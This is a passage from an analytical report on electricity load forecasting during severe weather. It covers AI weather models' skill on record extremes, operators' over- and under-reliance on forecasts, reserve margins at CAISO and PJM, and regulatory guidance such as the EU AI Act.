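The sizes of the errors in Fern and Elliott suggest that a forecast distribution for severe cold should be much wider than one based on ordinary days. If PJM's day-ahead forecast for 27 January had been a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%, the chance of a peak load as low as the actual one would have been about one in 140. The same assumption made PJM's load on the second morning of Elliott a one-in-1,200 event. With a standard deviation of 6%, the chances become about one in nine and one in 17, so neither load would have been unusual.

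They do not show that a wider distribution would be calibrated. PJM's model may instead forecast too little load whenever temperatures plunge in strong wind, and too much whenever heavy snow closes schools. If so, the two errors are predictable, and better inputs would help more than wider intervals. Telling whether the errors are predictable or the distribution is too narrow would require data from more storms of each kind. The separate days of Fern add little evidence, because the same cold bias in the weather forecasts affected most of the week.

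Results from other operators are also inconclusive. Miller finds that peak forecasts were 5 to 12% too high at PJM, MISO and ERCOT, while two utilities in the icy Southeast, Southern Company and Duke Energy Carolinas, tended to forecast too low. Miller also notes that operators have an incentive to forecast high. If a published forecast includes a safety margin, load should usually fall below it, so a forecast that is too high is not evidence of a fault. Operators can avoid this confusion by stating which quantile the forecast represents.

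PJM could run a fairer test, and avoid the forecaster's dilemma, by using all the days on which it forecast a load above, say, 140 GW. If the forecasts are meant as medians, load should exceed them on about half of those days.

### Learned weather models in record extremes

In its account of Fern, PJM does not say which weather models its forecasts used, so the 6°F error is not evidence for or against AI weather models. These models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Grid operators' main concern is whether they can forecast cold more severe than any they learned from.

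*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast horizons. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by more. Their forecasts of record cold were too warm, whereas the forecasts for Fern were too cold. By PJM's reasoning, each degree too warm would make the load forecast about 1 GW too low.

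Comparing errors only on days when records were broken favours models that predict extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The finding that the AI models predicted too few records is stronger evidence, because the number of predicted records includes any false alarms.

Part of the cause may be how developers trained these models. A model trained to minimise the average error of a single forecast will tend to blend the possible outcomes. Suppose a cold front has an even chance of arriving, and the temperature will be −15°C if it does and 5°C if it doesn't. The blended forecast is −5°C. On the invented grid from the discussion of Elliott, where backup heaters start at −5°C, that forecast implies a load of 37.5 GW. The loads at the two possible temperatures are 49.5 and 32.5 GW, which average 41 GW. An ensemble that keeps both possibilities avoids this error and shows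 the operator that load could reach 49.5 GW.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI model, then tested whether it could extrapolate to category 5 storms. It could not forecast them, although its accuracy for ordinary global weather hardly changed. When the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. A model might likewise learn about a Texas freeze from severe cold in other regions, although the experiment did not cover cold.

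Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* that AI models forecast the February 2021 freeze substantially better than ECMWF's physics-based model. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of the same year, the AI models matched ECMWF's model at individual locations but did worse over the whole region and period. Each result covers one event, so neither shows how AI models perform in freezes or heatwaves generally.

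Newer models have made some of the early results out of date. In the 2026 study of record heat by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, two AI models that produce ensembles were better calibrated than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. AI models have also done well in live hurricane forecasting. Lowry (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, September 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at five days, and matched them on storm strength.

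Live hurricane forecasts are strong evidence because those storms cannot have been in the training data. But hurricanes form every year, so a model has many past examples to learn from, and a model that forecasts a storm's path well may still forecast temperature badly. Before relying on such a model in a freeze, an operator would need the record-heat test repeated for record cold, over several winters, using forecasts made as far ahead as gas plants have to be scheduled.

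## In the control room up to 2026: how operators use forecasts and what limits over-reliance

A forecast affects the grid only through what operators do with it. Operators over-rely on a forecast if they follow it when the available evidence gives them reason to doubt it, and under-rely on it if they override it when the evidence supports it. In recent years, US operators have tended to be cautious, adding large margins to their forecasts and starting extra plants before storms. The published figures show how much they added, but not whether they added it on the right days.

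### Why a good record discourages checking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which people supervised automated systems, many in simulated cockpits. It describes two related problems. Complacency means checking the system too rarely, and it appears mostly when people have other tasks at the same time. Automation bias means giving the system's output too much weight compared with other evidence. People then miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation that they had the information to reject. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them.

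Control room staff are busiest with other tasks during a storm. ERCOT expects machine learning to help its operators make faster decisions "during critical moments", but according to Parasuraman and Manzey, people are also least likely to check a system's output at these moments.

Checking a forecast less after a long run of good results is reasonable if future days resemble past ones. Suppose a forecast fails badly on 30% of storm days and on 0.1% of all other days. In a year without storms, an operator has a 69% chance of seeing no bad failures. After 365 checks with nothing wrong, the operator will probably check less carefully the next winter. Those checks are good evidence about mild days but not about storms, and the forecast has a 30% chance of failing badly on the first storm day.

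### Dropping a good model after one miss

Under-reliance is also well documented. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants see a statistical model's forecasts before they chose between the model and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

One miss is usually weak evidence against a model. Suppose an operator is 95% sure that a model is sound, and that a sound model misses by more than 3% on one cold day in twenty, while a faulty one does so on one in five. After one such miss, the probability that the model is sound falls to 83%. After three in a row it falls to 23%, but only if the misses are independent, which they rarely are within one storm.

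Dietvorst and colleagues found in a later study that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some freedom to adjust may therefore keep operators from abandoning a good model, though their adjustments could also make the forecast worse.

### Experiments with stated probabilities

Telling people how uncertain a forecast is might reduce both errors. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked participants to manage a road maintenance company. Each evening they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $6,000. It therefore pays to salt whenever

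probability of freezing > 1,000 / 6,000 ≈ 17%

A forecast low slightly above freezing doesn't show whether the chance of freezing is 5% or 40%. At 40%, leaving the roads untreated costs $2,400 on average. Participants who also received the probability of freezing salted more often when they should have and less often when it was unnecessary, and they trusted the forecasts more. When the team made the forecasts less accurate, participants who saw only the forecast low became reluctant to act, while those who also saw the probability were less affected.

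LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a similar task to study false alarms. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a decision aid's advice on whether to salt roads. They followed the advice less when the aid had given many false alarms. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

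These results support giving operators probabilities, with some reservations. The participants were not grid operators, they made one decision at a time, and they soon learned the result, whereas an operator may wait years for the next comparable storm. The probabilities also have to be calibrated. If an event forecast at 5% really has a 40% chance of happening, the operator would make the wrong decision with more confidence.

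### The IEA Wind forecast games

IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, designed a task closer to grid operation. Players had to decide how much of an offshore wind farm's output to sell when strong winds might force its turbines to shut down. According to IEA Wind (2020), about 5% of cases, those with large forecast errors, cause 95% of the costs in a month or year. Avoiding those errors is therefore worth more than improving the average forecast by 1 or 2%.

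IEA Wind (2021) gives the payoffs, in the game's own currency.

| Share of output sold | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| 50% | 0 | +2,500 |

If p is the probability of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 × (1 − 2p) on average and selling half earns 2,500 × (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/3, so a player should sell half when a shutdown is more likely than that. Mohrlen's *Overview, Demonstration and Results of Probabilistic Forecasting Game* reports that the probabilistic forecasts came from an ensemble of 75 weather model runs. If the ensemble is calibrated, the player should sell half when more than 25 of the runs lead to a shutdown.

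A single forecast isn't enough for this decision. Suppose the average forecast is 23 metres per second, just below the usual shutdown speed of 25, but 30 of the 75 runs exceed 25. The probability of a shutdown is then 40%. A player who sees only the average forecast may sell everything, which would earn 1,000 on average, compared with 1,500 for selling half.

Players can also be too cautious in this game. Selling half never loses money, so it appeals to anyone who fears a visible loss. But when the chance of a shutdown is only 10%, selling half gives up an average of 1,750 per case.

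The first game, in 2020, had 105 registered participants and 12 cases. Players saw three single-number forecasts and the probabilistic forecast together, so their choices don't show which of these influenced them. In the second game, players had 20 cases with single-number forecasts, then 20 with probabilistic ones, and reported how confident they were. Because the probabilistic cases always came second, any improvement could also have come from practice. Giving half of the players the probabilistic cases first would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the forecasts.

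Players were anonymous, so we can't tell from the first game how grid operators in particular performed. Experiments with working operators are scarce, and the best evidence of their behaviour is what they do on the job.

### Manual adjustments in California

Operators at CAISO, California's grid operator, routinely change the load forecast by hand. After the day-ahead market, CAISO runs a step called residual unit commitment, which schedules more plants if the market has not secured enough capacity to meet forecast load. Operators add a margin to the load forecast at this stage to cover errors in the load, wind and solar forecasts. They add another margin in the real-time markets.

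Hildebrandt, who heads CAISO's independent market monitor, describes in *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2024) how these margins changed in 2023. In late May, operators began making much smaller real-time adjustments for the evening. On 20 July, the adjustments averaged only 710 MW from 16:00 to 21:00. Conditions changed quickly that evening, after the market had scheduled more than 8,000 MW of exports. CAISO had enough capacity for its own customers but barely enough to supply the exports as well, and it declared the lowest level of energy emergency.

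Operators raised the adjustments sharply the next day and kept them higher for the rest of the year. Hildebrandt thinks a larger adjustment would probably have reduced the exports and left more room on 20 July. That is a good reason for a larger margin on similar evenings, but a weaker one for applying it every evening for five months, because one near miss is little evidence of how often such evenings occur.

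By 2025 the evening adjustments were smaller again, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), also by the market monitor. The average between 18:00 and 19:00 was about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market, roughly 400 MW below the evening peaks of the two previous years, but the largest hourly average in the morning rose from about 70 to 770 MW. The monitor calls CAISO an outlier among the western grids that share its real-time market for the size and frequency of its 15-minute adjustments.

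Most of the 1,400 MW that operators add is probably a safety margin, not a correction for a forecast they believe is too low. In the 5-minute market, which runs closer to delivery, they added only about 430 MW in the same hour. The margin also secures plants that can change output quickly and limits exports when supply is tight.

The margin costs retailers money because they buy the extra power at the 15-minute price and sell it back at the 5-minute price, which is usually lower in the evening. If the price gap were $20 per MWh, the 970 MW difference between the two adjustments would cost them $19,400 an hour.

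Operators also block instructions from the market software that don't fit actual conditions, for example when the model has used a faulty meter reading. In 2025, they blocked 12% more start-up, shutdown and similar instructions than in 2024. About 63% of the blocked instructions were to shut a plant down. This is some evidence that operators check the software's instructions and that, when they disagree, they mostly keep plants running.

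### PJM's precautions in January 2024

A year after Elliott, PJM prepared for Winter Storm Gerri by scheduling plants that the market alone would not have started. *Winter Storm Gerri Markets Review* (Ciabattoni and Chmielewski, 2024) reports how much capacity PJM committed this way and how much uplift it paid to plants.

| Day in January 2024 | Precautionary commitments | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|
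| Saturday 13 | below 1,000 MW | $3.2 million |
| Sunday 14 | below 9,000 MW | $4.7 million |
| Monday 15 | 10,140 MW | $20.3 million |
| Tuesday 16 | 15,189 MW | $12.4 million |
| Wednesday 17 | 14,009 MW | $6.4 million |
| Thursday 18 | below 2,000 MW | $2.4 million |

Total uplift from 12 to 22 January, including the quiet days after the storm, was $53.5 million. The precautions probably account for most of it, though RTO Insider attributes the whole sum to them. About $33 million came from the day-ahead market, and over 90% of that went to steam plants, which are slow to start.

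PJM committed 38% more capacity on Wednesday than on Monday, but uplift was less than a third as high. Energy prices spiked on Wednesday morning, so market revenue probably covered more of the plants' costs. A precaution therefore costs more when the storm turns out to be mild than when it is severe, which makes it look worst in hindsight on the days when nothing happened.

PJM had reasons to schedule more plants besides doubts about its load forecast, which proved accurate in this storm. Buyers had bid for much less power than PJM expected customers to use. For Tuesday's evening peak, their bids came to 122,246 MW and PJM's forecast was 131,337 MW. PJM had also recently seen plants fail in the cold, and exports were higher than those scheduled in the day-ahead market.

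There was no reserve shortage during the storm, but that doesn't show whether the precautions were worth the money, because they may have prevented a shortage or been unnecessary. A rough calculation shows how effective they would have to be. Suppose that avoiding load shedding is worth $10,000 per megawatt-hour and that, without the precautions, PJM might have had to cut 2,000 MW for eight hours. Those cuts would cost $160 million, so spending $53.5 million is worthwhile if the precautions lower the chance of such cuts by at least 33 percentage points.

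PJM's uplift has since grown. PJM's *January 2025 Cold Weather Update* (2025) reports uplift of $47.0 million on 19 January 2025 and $97.5 million the next day. Yet PJM's *Informational Update on Winter Operations* (2025) describes good load forecasting that month and plants scheduled according to risk. During Winter Storm Fern, uplift reached about $800 million. By the same reasoning, precautions at that price would have to avoid about 80,000 MWh of load shedding, five times the cuts in the example. Higher gas prices and longer storms can also raise uplift, so its growth doesn't measure caution alone.

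### Too much trust or too much caution

The record from California and PJM contains more evidence of operators' caution about forecasts than of their trust in them. This comparison is biased because the accounts always include caution but reveal over-reliance only when a forecast fails. An operator who never checks whether the forecast is reliable can go through several mild winters without a recorded problem.

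Averages also can't show whether operators are cautious at the right times. Suppose a forecast is far too low on 10 of 100 winter evenings. One operator adds 1,400 MW every evening, while another adds it on only 15 evenings, including eight of the 10 bad ones.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad forecasts followed without a margin | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Good forecasts raised unnecessarily | 90 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
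| Average addition | 1,400 MW | 210 MW |

The first operator is safer but did not respond to any evidence about individual evenings. The second did respond to such evidence and added only 15% as much on average, but missed two dangerous evenings. Which operator does better overall depends on the cost of a shortage. California's average adjustments don't show which operator CAISO's staff resemble, although the staff's largest additions in 2025 mostly coincided with unusual weather, in mid-March and during a heatwave in late May.

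Errors in individual storms have also gone in different directions. In December 2022, PJM's staff gave too much weight to a morning of low load and too little to the approaching cold. In January 2026, PJM prepared for a record load that did not arrive. In both cases PJM misjudged particular conditions, and a general rule to trust forecasts more, or less, would have corrected only one of the errors.

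### Reserves that grow with uncertainty

A safeguard that works automatically doesn't depend on an operator noticing that something is wrong. The machine-learned estimate that can override Australia's traditional reserve rule is called the Forecast Uncertainty Measure. The market operator, AEMO, uses it to decide when to warn of a reserve shortage. For the second of its three warning levels, the required reserve is

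required reserve = max(output of the largest unit that could fail, Forecast Uncertainty Measure)

If the largest unit produces 750 MW and the estimated uncertainty is 400 MW, AEMO requires 750 MW. If the estimate rises to 1,300 MW in a heatwave, it requires 1,300 MW. The model can raise the requirement but never lower it below the traditional rule, which is a sensible limit on trust in the model. The design still fails if the model underestimates its uncertainty in unfamiliar weather. If it estimated 900 MW when errors could reach 3,000 MW, the requirement would look cautious because it exceeded 750 MW.

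California's grid operator, CAISO, uses quantile regression on forecasts of load, wind and solar to estimate how large the net load error could be. Its market monitor compared the results for 2025 with their targets.

| Use | Target coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-responding reserve, 15-minute market | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Fast-responding reserve, 5-minute market | 97.5% | 97.0% upward, 97.2% downward |
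| Hourly test of whether each grid has enough flexible capacity | 95% | about 88 to 92% |

The first shortfall means that errors exceeded the requirement in 3.3% of cases instead of 2.5%, or about a third more often than intended. A simpler method, which takes the required percentile of recent errors for the same hour, came closer to the target, with coverage of 97.4% upward and 97.6% downward, but it required about 10% more capacity on average. In 69% of intervals, the monitor found no statistically significant relation between the regression's main input and the size of past errors, so the more complex method often had little useful information to work with.

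Results were worse in the hourly test because the model learns from errors in forecasts issued 45 to 55 minutes ahead, while the test uses forecasts issued up to 102.5 minutes ahead, which are less accurate. Coverage was therefore worst at the end of each hour. The simpler method had the same problem, so the fault comes from the data, not the choice of model.

Operators choose the percentile for the day-ahead margin themselves. CAISO's procedure calls for the 50th percentile when uncertainty is moderate and allows the 75th or 97.5th when loads or forecast uncertainty are higher. The monitor used the size of each day's margin to estimate which percentile operators had chosen.

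| Percentile chosen in 2025 | Days | Average margin | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% of the year | 0 MW | – |
| 50th, peak hours only | 48 | 1,538 MW | 81% |
| 50th, most of the day | 71 | 1,052 MW | 79% |
| 75th | 41 | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 97.5th | 15 | 2,732 MW | 98% |

A margin at the 50th percentile should be sufficient half of the time, but it was sufficient in about 80% of cases, so an operator who chose it got a more cautious margin than its name suggests. This is partly because the model predicts the largest of the four quarter-hourly errors in each hour, while the monitor checks each of the four. If the errors were independent, a margin that covers the largest half of the time would cover each one 84% of the time. They are not independent, so this explains some of the excess but probably not all of it.

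The coverage of 98% at the highest setting is the most relevant figure for extreme conditions, but it is based on only 15 days. Each of the model's estimates of the 97.5th percentile also depends on just four or five past observations. In 2025, the largest day-ahead error was 6,500 MW, far above the 97.5th percentile of about 2,600 MW. None of these coverage figures is broken down by weather, so they don't show whether the margins would hold in a record heatwave.

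A cap on reserve requirements could make the shortfall worse. CAISO limits the requirement for its fast-responding reserve to about the 99th percentile of errors from recent months and the same season a year earlier, so that a faulty estimate can't set it absurdly high. The upward cap took effect in about 7% of 15-minute market intervals, compared with an expected 1%. In unprecedented weather, the cap would also lower a correct estimate, keeping reserves from growing when they are needed most.

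In May 2026, CAISO introduced imbalance reserves in its day-ahead market, which serve the same purpose as the manual day-ahead margin. CAISO first set them at the 90th percentile and will consider the 97.5th for every hour of every day. The monitor objects that operators chose a percentile that high on only 4% of days in 2025. This is a good argument against using it every day, but it holds only if the operators' choices were about right.

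### Warnings and second models

An out-of-range warning means that tomorrow's inputs are unlike the training data. Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose a forecast fails badly on five days a year, and a warning appears on four of them and on 5% of the other 360 days. The operator then receives 22 warnings a year, 18 of them false. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that people will start to ignore such a warning, and that a stated probability would work better than an alarm. The display could show an 18% chance that load will be far above the forecast, compared with about 0.3% on a day without a warning.

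The absence of a warning can also mislead operators. If they rely on the warning system, they may stop looking for problems it was not designed to detect, such as a school closure or a failing gas pipeline. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as an error of omission.

A second load model helps operators check the forecast only if it fails on different days. If two models each fail on 10% of storm days and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of those days. If half of each model's failures come from a weather forecast that both use, they fail together on about 5%, and operators can mistake their agreement for confirmation. A useful second model should therefore have a different source of weather data as well as a different design.

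When forecasts disagree and there is no rule for choosing between them, staff under pressure can pick the one that fits the plan they have already made.

### Written fallback rules

A fallback rule sets out in advance what operators should do when they have reason to doubt the forecast. For example, if the forecast temperature is below the coldest in the training data, the rule could require them to plan for the highest of three models' load forecasts plus the largest under-forecast from past cold spells. If the models forecast 66, 68 and 71 GW and the largest past under-forecast was 5 GW, operators would prepare for 76 GW.

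Such a rule protects against complacency because the temperature triggers it, whether or not staff are suspicious of the forecast. It can also keep staff from dropping the model after one bad day, if it specifies how much evidence they need before they stop using a forecast. The alarms described earlier, which are based on past errors, could supply that threshold for problems that last weeks, but they are too slow for a two-day storm.

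The rule can fail if its trigger is wrong. A temperature threshold would not respond to a mild evening when the wind drops, or to cold that the weather forecast misses. The rule can also take effect too late. In January 2026, PJM had to commit gas plants for a whole weekend by Friday morning, so a rule based on the next day's forecast could not have influenced that decision. And if the rule adds a large margin too often, staff will look for reasons to make exceptions.

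People lose skills they don't use, which also weakens a rule requiring staff to forecast by hand. Someone who has not made a load forecast for five years may do worse than the model, even in weather absent from the model's training data.

### Storm drills and a record for similar days

Experiencing an automated aid's failures during training seems to limit over-reliance more than warnings about them do. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

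Grid operators could build similar drills from old storms by showing staff the forecasts in the order they arrived. Staff would recognise a famous storm, so trainers should change the dates and some of the numbers. They should also include storms in which the forecast was right. If the forecast fails in every drill, overriding it is always the best choice, and staff will learn to rely on it too little. With both kinds of storm, trainers can count how many bad forecasts staff catch and how many good ones they reject, which records of real operations don't include.

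A simpler measure is to display the forecast's record on similar days next to the forecast. An operator expecting a low of −12°C could see that load exceeded the forecast's 95% quantile on three of the 12 past days below −10°C. If the forecast were calibrated, load would exceed that quantile on less than one of those 12 days on average. Showing this record would help keep a good annual average from falsely reassuring operators.

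With so few days, the display needs to show how uncertain the miss rate is. Three misses in 12 days are compatible with a true miss rate from about 5% to 57%, even if the days are independent. The record can also be out of date. ERCOT retrains some of its tools every day, so last winter's results for those tools came from differently trained models. To show how the current model would have performed in the old storms, the operator has to train it without them and then run it on them.

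Each extra display also takes attention, and it offers no protection if operators have no time to read it in a storm. CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022, partly because operators already face too much data and a growing mental load.

### Guidance and law

In North America, the guidance specific to AI is mostly voluntary. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations treats these tools as support for human operators, who remain responsible for the decisions. The paper is not a reliability standard, so NERC can't penalise an operator for ignoring it. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM draws on its own trials to list five needs that a company must meet to use AI successfully over the long term, and warns that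 the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

NERC's binding standards affect forecasts more indirectly. TOP-002-5, for example, requires grid operators to have a written process for extreme cold. The process must include a method for setting reserves and one for making an hourly forecast for the next five days. The operator chooses the method, and the standard does not require evidence that the forecasts are calibrated.

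The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance directly. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

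This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design.

The duty may not cover load forecasts. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that decides when to disconnect customers to prevent a collapse could fit this description. A day-ahead load forecast fits less well, because it protects the grid only indirectly and operators need it for ordinary scheduling. A European operator could therefore use a forecast with a badly calibrated tail and still comply.

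Even where the duty applies, awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not reliably prevent the bias. For stronger evidence, a regulator could require operators to run drills with planted forecast errors and report how often their staff catch them.
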